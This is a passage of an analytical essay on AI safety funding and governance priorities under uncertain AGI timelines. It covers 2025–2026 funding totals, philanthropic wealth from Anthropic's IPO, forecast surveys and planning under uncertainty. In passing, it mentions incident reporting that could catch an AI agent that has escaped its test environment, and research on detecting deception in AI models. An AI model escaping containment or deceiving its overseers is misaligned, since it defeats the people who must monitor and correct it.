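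The figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which tracks grants by all the main funders, add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some grants twice because funders also give through each other. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives mostly to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, planned to distribute $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. This is evidence against the worry that good projects have run out, although larger budgets can also lower standards. Haste also causes problems. The company that runs the fund's grant process admitted that the round had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators had recommended never went forward.

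Whether spending $1.85 billion a year is fast depends on how much capital is available. Cook and Corlouer assumed $4 billion, which would make the rate 46% a year. But they reached that estimate by taking 15% of $32.3 billion in total wealth, $17 billion of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed weeks later, wiping out much of the capital that their funder was supposed to be saving. Without his money, the same method gives $2.3 billion.

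However, *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from an estimate that AI companies have created about $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. The estimate is by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. If 15% of those assets went to AI safety, as Cook and Corlouer assumed for the earlier fortune, the field would have $55 billion. Spending $1.85 billion a year would then use 3.3% of that money annually, close to the rate they criticised.

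### Wealth from AI companies

Anthropic's IPO on 19 November 2026 created much of this new wealth. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of giving. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion at the 23 November closing price of $87.64. Employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, and the company will match this with roughly $53 billion more, estimated at $95 a share. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price.

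Without the founders' pledges, the total was about $156 billion at $95 a share. It is all stock, so it changes with the share price, and four days later it was $144 billion. Even 1.3% of the lower figure would match the total Manifund expects AI safety funders to give this year. Nobody knows what share will go to AI risk, and much of it may go to global health or other causes.

Very little of the expected charitable windfall from Anthropic's IPO can be donated yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The founders may have to wait up to a year after the IPO to do so with most of theirs, and the company has announced no timetable for the fund. The founders' pledges are also not legally binding. Some members of the AI Futures Project think AI will more likely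 than not surpass top experts before 2028. If it does, the founders may be able to donate most of their shares only weeks beforehand.

Existing funders can cover that gap, and *we need unhobbled donors* argues that only they can, since new donors may not be ready in time. It also argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. If the new money does arrive, a dollar that an existing funder saved until 2028 will be a smaller share of the total funding. Cook and Corlouer tried adding new donors to their model and doubted that this would change the advice much. But they found that a funder with ten times the money should spend a much larger share of it each year, and that its discounted chance of success would be about 67% instead of 32%.

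### Saving for the intelligence explosion

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, researchers at Forethought, have argued that large donors should do nearly the opposite. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their conversation about the period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They suggest that investments might grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that donors could use the proceeds to hire enormous numbers of AI researchers, which would remove today's shortage of staff. They reject the idea that a donor must spend everything before AGI arrives.

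Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports that MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's figure is 30–50%. Spread evenly, MacAskill's estimate comes to about 1.5% a year and Manifund's to 9–15%. MacAskill's rate is even lower than the one Dickens recommended for a ten-year median timeline, and Manifund's is closer to Cook and Corlouer's results for a median timeline of 2040 than for 2030.

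Manifund mainly argues that other donors' wealth is growing too. In its example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's funding. If the donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, the $10 billion will be 1% of annual funding, which will have reached $1 trillion because other donors also hold shares in AI companies and many more donors will be giving. If impact depends on a donor's share of total funding, waiting increases a donor's impact only if their wealth grows faster than everyone else's giving.

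A donor's impact depends on their share of total spending mainly when donors compete with each other or with opponents, as in political campaigns or lobbying over a bill. Research is different because a good study can be useful however many others exist. Saving is therefore easier to defend for research that AI systems could do later than for governance work. Investment returns also cannot help a donor influence negotiations that have already ended.

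MacAskill and Davidson see several weaknesses in their own case. New funding may crowd out existing funding, a sudden rush of spending may attract fraudsters, and donors' values may change while they wait. They suggest that donors could guard against changes in their values by irrevocably giving control to independent foundations, which the Anthropic founders' pledges do not do. MacAskill also worries that learning to give well may take years of experience, however much AI labour is available. If so, making small grants now would help donors learn to make much larger ones later.

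Zvi Mowshowitz called the argument for saving "bonkers" in a response quoted in the discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. He argued that by the time the money is ready, people will either have already lost or be doing so well that funding is plentiful, and the best moments to act will have passed either way. Another participant replied that MacAskill cares more than Mowshowitz about how good the future is if humanity survives, and that decisions about this may come during or after the intelligence explosion. As in the earlier disagreement over takeover impact and trajectory impact, the more a donor values improving a future that people survive to see, the stronger the reason to save.

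The older models miss one advantage of saving in AI shares, which is that the shares would probably rise most if AI advances quickly, when a donor most needs money. But they could fall sharply if governments restrict AI development, so a donor who holds them profits from the outcome that many AI governance grants try to prevent. Manifund's bulletin reports that Coefficient Giving donates its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, to keep its policy funding independent. The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. If more funders adopt such rules, much of the new wealth will be unavailable for efforts to regulate the companies that created it, and money without those ties will be more valuable to governance than its size suggests.

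## When a distant arrival justifies giving AI governance lower priority

Donors who save for the intelligence explosion still plan to spend their money on AI, but people who expect transformative AI to be decades away may conclude that AI governance deserves less money and labour now. They can save their resources for later work on AI, move them to another cause such as malaria or pandemic preparedness, or stay in AI governance and work on harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and poor working conditions. Some of these moves are easier to undo than others. An official who moves from work on catastrophic risk to work on hiring software keeps much of the same expertise and could move back within months, but a funder who closes a programme and funds malaria work may need years to rebuild the programme.

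The case for moving resources has three premises:

- Transformative AI will probably not arrive for decades.
- Governance work done now will probably turn out to be misdirected, or other people would do it later anyway.
- The same money and labour would do more good elsewhere now.

None of these premises makes a late catastrophe less bad than an early one. Apart from the small yearly chance that some other disaster comes first, a distant arrival date matters only because it changes how much today's work can achieve.

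### What counts as far off

Helen Toner (2025) explains in *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that the meaning of "long timelines" has changed. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought that extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years. Preparing for it could take years or decades, so they wanted to start at once. People with long timelines saw no evidence that it would come within about 30 years. They thought preparation was a waste of time and wanted to work on bias, surveillance and labour conditions instead. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks this was a perfectly sensible disagreement. But many people known for long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, as Ord notes in the Forethought essay. That used to be the short-timelines position, and the people who held it wanted to start preparing.

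Toner recalls a 2016 article that spent 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose dates are among the latest that any large group gives today, now implies a chance of around 15% by then. (This spreads the panel's probabilities evenly between the years it named.)

A reader of Toner's essay on the EA Forum objected that long timelines had shortened only among people Toner knew in tech circles. Surveys of AI researchers cover a wider group, though still a technical one. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of four surveys in which the research group AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table compares these results with the survey that Ord relied on in 2014 and with the Forecasting Research Institute's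 panel.

| Survey | Year by which the chance reaches 50% | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, all experts (cited in 2014) | 2040 | 26 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, leading researchers (cited in 2014) | 2050 | 36 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, late 2024 | 2042 | 18 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 2050, if AGI exists before 2100 | 24 |

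The dates have moved both later and earlier. Researchers in 2016 gave a later date than the experts Ord cited in 2014, partly because the surveys defined the milestone differently. Within the AI Impacts series, the date moved 19 years earlier in eight years. Someone who read the 2016 result and put AI governance aside for thirty years would return to it in 2046, four years after the date researchers gave in 2024.

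These surveys are weak evidence for any particular year. Only 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and the organisers think that staff at the leading companies were underrepresented. When they asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. That is 56 years later than the date from their other question, a gap they could not fully explain, so people who want a late date can cite the 2098 result.

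A late median can also leave a substantial chance of arrival in the next few years. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' median was 24 years away, but they gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027. In 2024 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and lasting loss of human power. Ord compares an official who plans only for a preferred date to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the volcano beside the town will erupt next year.

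### How much of the value remains

Suppose a year of direct work now is worth 1 unit if transformative AI arrives within ten years, 0.3 if it arrives in 10 to 20 years, and 0.1 if it arrives later. The value falls because it is harder to foresee which work will help when arrival is further away, and because later workers would do the same job. The table applies these values to five timelines. All the figures except the panel's probabilities are invented.

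| Timeline | Within 3 years | 3 to 10 years | 10 to 20 years | Later or never | Median | Value of direct work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's | 25% | 35% | 20% | 20% | 8 years | 0.68 |
| Late median, wide | 10% | 25% | 25% | 40% | 16 years | 0.465 |
| Late median, narrow | 1% | 4% | 75% | 20% | 16 years | 0.295 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 5% | 11% | 17% | 67% | about 30 years | 0.28 |
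| Distant | 1% | 4% | 15% | 80% | over 20 years | 0.175 |

Two of the timelines have a median of 16 years, which matches the researchers' date of 2042. The wide one gives a 35% chance of arrival within ten years and the narrow one gives 5%, so direct work is worth about 60% more on the wide one. Justifying a lower priority therefore requires arguing that early arrival is unlikely, which is a much stronger claim than that late arrival is more likely.

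The distant timeline includes that stronger claim, and under it direct work is worth about a quarter of what it is worth on the planner's timeline. Whether a worker should leave AI governance then depends on the alternative. The worker should stay on every timeline in the table if another cause offers 0.1 units for the same year of work, and leave on every timeline if it offers 0.8. The planner's timeline and the distant one lead to different choices only when the alternative is worth between 0.175 and 0.68 units.

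If the planner became certain that AGI would not arrive in the next three years, through the end of 2029, and the other probabilities rose in proportion, direct work would fall from 0.68 to 0.57. Even a correct argument that AGI will not exist by 2030 could therefore leave most of the case for governance work intact.

The distant timeline's total of 0.175 is sensitive to its least certain input. Nearly half of that total comes from arrivals more than twenty years away. For those arrivals, the assumption that work done now keeps 0.1 of its value is a guess. If it kept 0.3, the total would be 0.335.

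A distant arrival date also makes some AI work more valuable. Under the invented returns used earlier, a year of recruiting is worth 2.7 on the planner's timeline and 4.8 on the distant one. Levin's leverage weights lower the distant figure to about 1.7, still far above the figure for direct work. Someone who accepts both the distant timeline and these returns should consider moving from direct work to building the field, as Ord advised in 2014, before considering leaving AI.

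### Whether the near dates are hype

Some critics trace the belief that advanced AI will arrive soon to the companies that profit from it. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), published two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, is sceptical of claims that AI is improving itself. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report on the company's acceleration, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors.

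The objection about policy is that governments may plan around the scenarios that company leaders describe and neglect everything else. When a chief executive announces AGI, a government should weigh the evidence from the rest of the field before dividing its effort among near, medium and distant risks. This objection doesn't require AGI to be far off, since governments might well conclude from all the evidence that it is near.

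Some industry predictions are also impossible to check. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital ended his predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score this in a year, because the prediction comes with no definition of AGI. Benaich scored his own ten predictions from the previous year and found that two came true, five partly did and three failed.

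A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to give a claim less weight, but the record of forecasts limits how much less. Todd found that company leaders' recent forecasts were more accurate than those of most people with nothing to sell. The researchers' median also moved earlier, even though few of them worked at the leading companies. A planner who ignored every company statement and METR's report would still have the researchers' surveys and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. On the invented values, direct work would then be worth roughly 0.3 to 0.5 units, well below 0.68 but well above its value under the distant timeline.

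Hype can also harm AI governance by eroding trust in it. Ord warns that if many years pass without transformative AI, people may consider the whole idea of AI risk discredited. Advocates make that more likely when they repeat the companies' earliest dates as firm predictions. The loss of trust would do the most harm if transformative AI arrives late, because patient work on governance could otherwise achieve a great deal in that case.

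The technical evidence for a distant date has also weakened. In early 2025, some sceptics argued that AGI would not exist, or even be close, by 2030. As a sign of slow progress, they pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that most people can solve, on which OpenAI's best models scored below 5%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The sceptics were right that a high score would not show that a system was AGI, but the test no longer supports their claim that progress is slow.

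Better arguments for delay concern what happens after AI becomes good at research. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam still expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology, and accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. The economist Noah Smith, who published the piece, thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not there is an intelligence explosion in 2027. Naam's calculation is therefore a reason to expect a slower takeoff, but it gives much less support to the idea that powerful AI is thirty years away.

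In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi disagrees with the forecast by Lifland and colleagues that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and puts the chance somewhat below 50%. Zvi worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report, but calls it a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance. On the distant timeline, transformative AI has a 1% chance of arriving within three years. Anyone who holds that view now has to explain why nearly all the well-informed people on both sides of this dispute are wrong.

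### Whether early work is misdirected

Work on the details of a distant technology often gets them wrong, but work that builds the ability to respond is useful whatever arrives. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for preparing governments for transformative AI, assumes that such AI may well come within ten years and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. It also assumes that governments will need years to build the capacity to govern it, so they cannot wait until it exists. The lead times of the EU's AI Act and its technical standards support that last assumption.

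The idea that other people will do the work later is also weaker if everyone who expects a late arrival leaves the field now, because fewer people will be available to do it. It is most plausible for work that companies have commercial reasons to do, such as making their products reliable, and least plausible for work without a paying customer, such as training inspectors.

The best-known plan from people who expect slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They compare AI to electricity. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each step can happen only so fast. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened the first central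 power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. This is their median outcome, and they deliberately attach no probabilities to it.

They do not conclude that governments should wait. Governments should pay for research on how criminals and others actually use AI, and monitor its failures, so that later decisions rest on better evidence. They should also invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. Many of the measures they recommend are "no regret" policies that help whatever AI turns out to be:

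- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press;
- hiring technical experts into government, and requiring developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent;
- setting up early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, more cautiously, promoting competition and the open release of models. They accept that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and want governments to be ready to change course. Because of this conflict, they doubt that compromise between the two views will work on every issue. They oppose licences for powerful models and other limits on who can have them, because these would concentrate the market in a few firms, and one flaw or leak could then affect everyone who depends on those firms.

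If that is right, some early work does more harm than good. Suppose, again with invented values, that a year spent on licensing rules is worth 1 unit if AI arrives within ten years, nothing if it arrives in 10 to 20 years, and −0.1 if it arrives later, because the rules have entrenched a few companies for no benefit. The work is worth 0.58 on the planner's timeline and −0.03 on the distant one. A distant date is therefore a strong reason to stop restrictive work that would do harm if AI developed slowly, but a much weaker reason to stop building resilience.

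Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the calculation. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are neither similar past events nor a precise model to derive them from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. They prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This is good advice for a government that must justify restrictions to people who don't share its forecast. But officials still have to decide how many staff to assign to AI rather than other work, and any answer gives some weight to each possibility. Their objection is better taken as a reason not to rely on small differences, such as that between 0.175 and 0.2.

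Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essays weaken the argument that slow change justifies giving AI governance lower priority. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May, they note that AI's economic effects have so far been ordinary, as they expected. But misuse can become dangerous long before AI transforms the economy, because a criminal who uses AI for an attack does not first have to redesign a factory or retrain a workforce. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that limits on access to a powerful model would hold for a few months at most, and want governments to use that time to strengthen defences. For example, governments could use AI to test the computer security of hospitals, schools and power grids, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that the US government has done little of this, since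 it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies.

A person who expects transformative AI in 2060 may still expect serious AI-enabled attacks in 2027. The later date does not lower the priority of defending against those attacks.

Narayanan has also made the forecast conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan says the framework holds unless and until the trend breaks, for example because AI begins to improve itself. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but does not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In August, according to their list of essays, *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. That fits Anthropic's estimate that Claude did none of the company's research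 fully autonomously that month. Someone has to watch for a break in the trend, and that is itself governance work, because outsiders can learn how fast AI is improving AI only if companies disclose it or let evaluators in.

Some people who expect AGI much later still work on AI risk and are convinced it is the right problem. Tsvi, a researcher who writes about AI alignment, once gave a median of about 2075, with a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi complains that people trying to prevent extinction put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. Tsvi wants more work on projects that take decades, including ways to enhance human intelligence so that later researchers have a better chance of solving alignment. Tsvi expects unaligned AGI to kill everyone, and so sees hardly any reason to leave the work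 because a late date allows more time for it.

### Present harms and other causes

The proposal to prioritize present harms assumes that AI problems are either near or distant. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argue that this division conflates four separate questions: whether the work concerns today's AI or much more capable systems, whether the effects are immediate or will last for generations, whether the harm is well understood or speculative, and whether it is moderate or extreme.

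The answers to the four questions often differ. Governments can already use face recognition to watch their citizens, and its immediate harms are well documented. But if it helps a dictatorship last for a century, the effects are long-term and extreme. A person who expects transformative AI in 2060 and drops all "long-term" work would stop working on that outcome, even though it does not depend on new AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that researchers say which of the four questions they disagree about, since people in supposedly opposite camps may then find they can work together.

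Kapoor and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence of such agreement in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint statement by people with opposite timelines who found that their policy priorities for the next few years largely overlapped. Incident reporting, for example, would help a regulator find both a biased benefits system and an AI agent that has escaped its test environment. Where one measure serves both purposes, moving an official from catastrophic risk to present harms sacrifices little work on catastrophic risk. The loss is greater for a measure such as a method for verifying an international limit on training runs, which does almost nothing for a person whom an algorithm has refused a loan.

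If advanced AI is far off, a donor has a much better case for giving to a cause outside AI than an experienced AI regulator has for leaving the field. AI governance is still a small field, and a specialist who leaves takes away skills that others need years to acquire. Money is easier to replace, since funding has grown faster than the supply of people who can spend it well.

### Conditions for a lower priority

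Giving a piece of AI governance work lower priority because arrival is distant is right when four conditions hold together:

- The chance of arrival soon enough for the work to matter is small. A late median is not enough.
- The work depends on details that are likely to change, such as rules written for one design of AI system. It does not build institutions or skills that take years to develop, or defend against attacks that existing AI already makes possible.
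- Someone will be able to take it up later, because the people and organisations it needs will still exist.
- The best alternative does more good than the value that remains.

The condition about early arrival is the hardest to meet in December 2026, and few forecasters' published estimates come close to meeting it. The other conditions are easier to meet for particular projects. For example, detailed licensing rules for robots that nobody has built could reasonably wait, even for a planner whose median arrival estimate is eight years away.

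A donor who believes the distant timeline, with its 5% chance of arrival within ten years, should switch from AI governance to another cause if that cause offers 0.2 units for the same money, because AI governance offers 0.175. If new evidence raised the 5% to 15%, with the later probabilities shrinking in proportion, AI governance would offer 0.26 and the donor should switch back. The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which probably err on the late side, already imply about 15%.

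## Planning when the arrival date is unknown

A donor who changed causes every time a forecast crossed a break-even point would have had trouble sticking to a plan in 2026. That August, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the interviewer Rob Wiblin (2026) recalled recording a video early in the year about why many AI experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. He said opinion was already shifting back toward earlier dates by the time he published it.

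Ord's planning argument starts from this instability. He thinks people respond to it with one of two mistakes. The first is to pick whichever date they like from the credible range. Ord expects many government ministers to do this when an expert tells them how uncertain the forecasts are. A minister who settles on 2045 can correctly say that nobody can prove that date wrong, but the same is true of 2029.

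The second mistake is to wait until the forecasters agree. In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that the uncertainty will probably last until events are upon us, so waiting would leave only the bluntest responses. The record so far supports him. Over about five years, the average Metaculus forecast for AGI went from roughly 50 years away to roughly five, and informed people still disagree by decades.

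### Hedging and betting

Ord recommends hedging, which means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Betting means acting as though early arrival will happen. A rough calculation shows where one becomes the other. If returns to effort are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, the best share of effort for early arrival is

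*pw* / (*pw* + 1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of early arrival and *w* is how many times as much is at stake if it happens. The hypothetical planner gives 25% to arrival within three years. If the stakes are equal, early arrival should get 25% of the effort, and if they are twice as high, it should get 40%. Giving it 90% makes sense only if 27 times as much is at stake. On the earlier timeline, where the probability is 50%, a factor of nine is enough. Someone who puts nearly everything into early arrival therefore needs either a very early timeline or an extreme view of the stakes.

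Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. A grantmaker who funds alternatives to meat says the same of charitable funders outside AI in *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more*. The grantmaker gives at least a 50% chance of transformative AI within one to six years and warns that these funders are not acting as if they believed anything similar.

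Ord sees specialists in AI risk as the opposite case and suspects that some of them are now betting rather than hedging. He admits he can't be sure, because nobody knows how the field divides its effort. One reader doubted that specialists hedge well, arguing that the field puts too much effort into alignment and too little into delaying AI, even though researchers are less likely to solve alignment in time if AI arrives sooner. Reports on other problems almost never discuss how to solve them if AI arrives soon.

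Ord fears that specialists will neglect work such as founding a research field or an organisation, doing foundational research, earning a doctorate, or rising through a large institution. Quicker work would be more valuable than most of these on a three-year timeline, but on a ten-year timeline a few of them might matter more than everything else the same person could have done.

A late arrival would also happen in a different world. If transformative AI comes in 2028, the US president and the leading companies will probably be the same as now. By 2035, a financial crash could have removed today's leading companies, China could have had 13 years to build a chip industry in response to American export controls, and it could have invaded Taiwan. Ord therefore advises people planning for late arrival to be less keen on schemes that depend on today's companies and officials, and less willing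 to compromise their values to please them. He also advises them to spend less time on the daily AI news.

Greenblatt replies that most people should still focus on early arrival, mainly because of leverage. He adds that other experts' later dates hardly change his own estimate. He also thinks work aimed at early arrival seldom does much harm if AI comes late, though people doing it should keep that possibility in mind. One reader was sceptical because AI companies such as Anthropic use the same premise, that powerful AI is coming soon, to argue that careful people should be the ones building at the frontier, which speeds AI up. Another reader answered that Greenblatt was not advising the companies' staff, who could not slow their employers down anyway. But people do choose to work for these companies and to fund them.

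Greenblatt is probably right about most of the work he has in mind. A method for detecting deception in AI models would be useful in 2028 and, with some revision, in 2040. His argument is weaker for any action that brings the arrival date forward.

### Early work now, late work later

Specialists can also defend doing early-arrival work now and leaving late-arrival work for later. The balance of effort matters over all the years until AI arrives, so a field that works only on early arrival today could still end up well balanced. If AI comes late, there will be time to do the late-arrival work then, and if it comes early, that work won't have been needed.

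The rule is sound for work that people can postpone. Suppose a study would take two years and would help only if AI arrives more than ten years from now. The planner can start it at the end of 2029 and lose nothing.

Delay affects work that must happen in sequence differently, though the loss may be smaller than advocates of such work imply. Suppose a programme takes ten years because each stage depends on the one before, as when states build trust through a series of limited agreements. On the planner's timeline, the programme has a 40% chance of finishing before AI arrives if it begins now and a 34% chance if it begins in three years, so the delay reduces its expected value by 15%.

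Compounding work loses far more when it starts late. At 20% growth a year, one unit of recruiting effort becomes 4.3 units after eight years. If it starts three years late, it has only five years to grow and becomes 2.5 units, a loss of 42%. The loss is smaller if the field is about to run out of mentors or candidates. Recruiting, founding organisations and training future teachers are therefore the clearest exceptions to the rule.

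The rule can also postpone the late work indefinitely. A planner who sees a 25% chance of arrival within three years, and sees the same chance again in each following year, will get the same answer every time. Ord came close to this with *The Precipice*. He was unsure whether to write it because he thought AGI might be too close, but he had time to write it and it had time to influence people. Setting aside a fixed share of effort for slow projects, whatever the current forecast, would guard against this.

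### Dividing the work

A community can prepare for every plausible arrival date without each member doing so. In an invented example, an official who already drafts AI rules can do 3 units of early-arrival work a year or 1 unit of late-arrival work. A student can do 0.2 units of early work or 1 of late work. If each splits the year evenly, together they produce 1.6 units of early work and 1 of late work. If the official does only early work and the student only late work, they produce 3 units of early work and 1 of late work. Specialising nearly doubles the early work without reducing the late work, even if both people have the same timeline.

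Delaney makes the same point about real jobs, arguing that staff at the leading AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very early arrival, and high-school students on later dates. Forethought similarly rates detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques as most valuable if AI comes soon. Supporting candidates for state or junior national office suits arrival in 2035 or 2045, because the candidates can use those posts to reach more powerful ones.

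Campos thinks planning for an entire probability distribution of arrival dates would be too demanding for individuals and even for most organisations. He suggests that they pick a year by which they want to have solved their part of the problem. But he thinks large funders should plan for the whole distribution. Although his own timeline was fairly short, he wanted them to fund work suited to late arrival, such as building an AI safety community in China.

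Choosing one year to plan around does less harm when other people have chosen different years, though it resembles the mistake of treating a median forecast as a deadline. It fails if everyone chooses the same year. Funders and career advisers are best placed to prevent that because they see many people's plans at once. To do it well, they would need to know how much effort already goes into preparing for each period, which Delaney has suggested someone measure.

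### Risky bets on an early date

Campos also argued that a short deadline justifies riskier strategies, and a reader of his post called such "plays for variance" extremely worrying. The reader thought they appeal mostly to people who treat a timeline as a single year or a very narrow range of dates. For someone with a realistic range, even a fairly early one, the reader argued, the losses if AI comes later would usually outweigh the gains if it comes quickly.

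The disagreement is about how large a bet's gain must be relative to its loss. Suppose a bet gains *G* if AI arrives early, with probability *p*, and loses *H* otherwise. It is worth making when *p* is greater than *H*/(*G* + *H*). On the planner's timeline, where *p* is 25% for the next three years, the gain must be more than three times the loss. On the earlier timeline, the gain only has to be larger than the loss.

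Campos's example, immediately backing founders who are good but not ideal, passes this test easily because the worst likely result is a mediocre organisation. He thought funders hesitate too much over such choices because caution is right in nearly every other field. He conceded that risk-taking was bad advice for many people, but thought the AI governance community was so cautious that it missed useful actions.

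The calculation is incomplete for bets whose losses fall on everyone. When many groups can each take a risky step alone, the step happens if any one of them misjudges it. Economists and philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to take a harmful step, there is about a 65% chance that at least one does. A funder known for lower standards will also attract applicants whom others have rejected. It is therefore easier to justify taking more risk with one's own grant or career than with a whole field's reputation.

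### Acting before the facts are in

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can still change how it develops but cannot tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is so embedded in daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was an early twentieth-century royal commission that thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. He recommended favoring decisions that are easy to correct.

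*Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026 by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, gives a similar answer for AI. It argues that predictions about technology are usually poor. A 1992 US law on home audio taping, for example, was nearly obsolete as soon as it passed because people began to use personal computers. But governments cannot wait for the facts either, because a competent regulator takes years to build. The paper therefore recommends that governments hold back from heavy regulation for now while they gather information, hire experts and create legal powers that they can adapt.

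Suppose a strict law is worth 100 units if dangerous AI arrives within three years and -30 if it does not. A government can pass the law now, prepare at a loss of 2 units and act on the first warning, or wait without preparing. Preparing raises its chance of acting in time from 10% to 60%.

| Choice (all figures invented) | 25% chance of early arrival | 50% chance of early arrival |
|---|---|---|
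| Pass the strict law now | 2.5 | **35** |
| Prepare, then act on a warning | **13** | 28 |
| Wait | 2.5 | 5 |

In this example, preparing is always better than waiting, but passing the law is better than preparing once the chance of early arrival exceeds 40%. That threshold depends heavily on how much time a warning gives. If a prepared government had a 90% chance of acting in time, the threshold would rise to 70%.

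In 2025, Clark worried about the right-hand column. He called the measures he had long advocated "no regret" actions, and said the stronger ones that an early arrival might require would be "regretful actions" if AI then came late. One critic took this as an excuse for an AI company to resist regulation. Another reader thought Clark was arguing for taking the stronger measures more seriously, and this reading fits the text better.

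The table lists the downsides of several measures if AI arrives late. The first four come mostly from Winter and Bullock and the last three from Clark.

| Measure | Benefit if AI arrives early | Cost if AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Government capacity to test models | Officials can already recognise a dangerous model | Public money, and tests that need constant rewriting |
| Reporting of incidents and test results to a regulator | The regulator sees warning signs before a disaster | Some paperwork for a few companies, and secrets for the government to protect |
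| More technical staff in government than current rules need | People are in place to write and enforce emergency rules | Salaries, and work those people could have done elsewhere |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can report a danger even if no law has been broken | Some frivolous lawsuits |
| Extreme security inside AI companies | Spies and insiders find it harder to steal models | Unpleasant working conditions, slower progress, and companies that later abandon strict security |
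| Compulsory outside testing before release | A regulator can catch a dangerous model before the public gets it | Delays to releases, and a political backlash |
| Dramatic public demonstrations of a misuse | Policymakers pay attention | Policymakers ignore the next warning, and someone may copy the misuse |

Some of the costs in the upper half are tiny. *Radical Optionality* estimates that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. No AI company objected to the basic idea during the consultation, but the government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. Many of these measures also help with ordinary problems. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, told Wiblin that many safeguards against catastrophe also make products more reliable and help prevent present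 harms, such as chatbots assisting teenage suicides.

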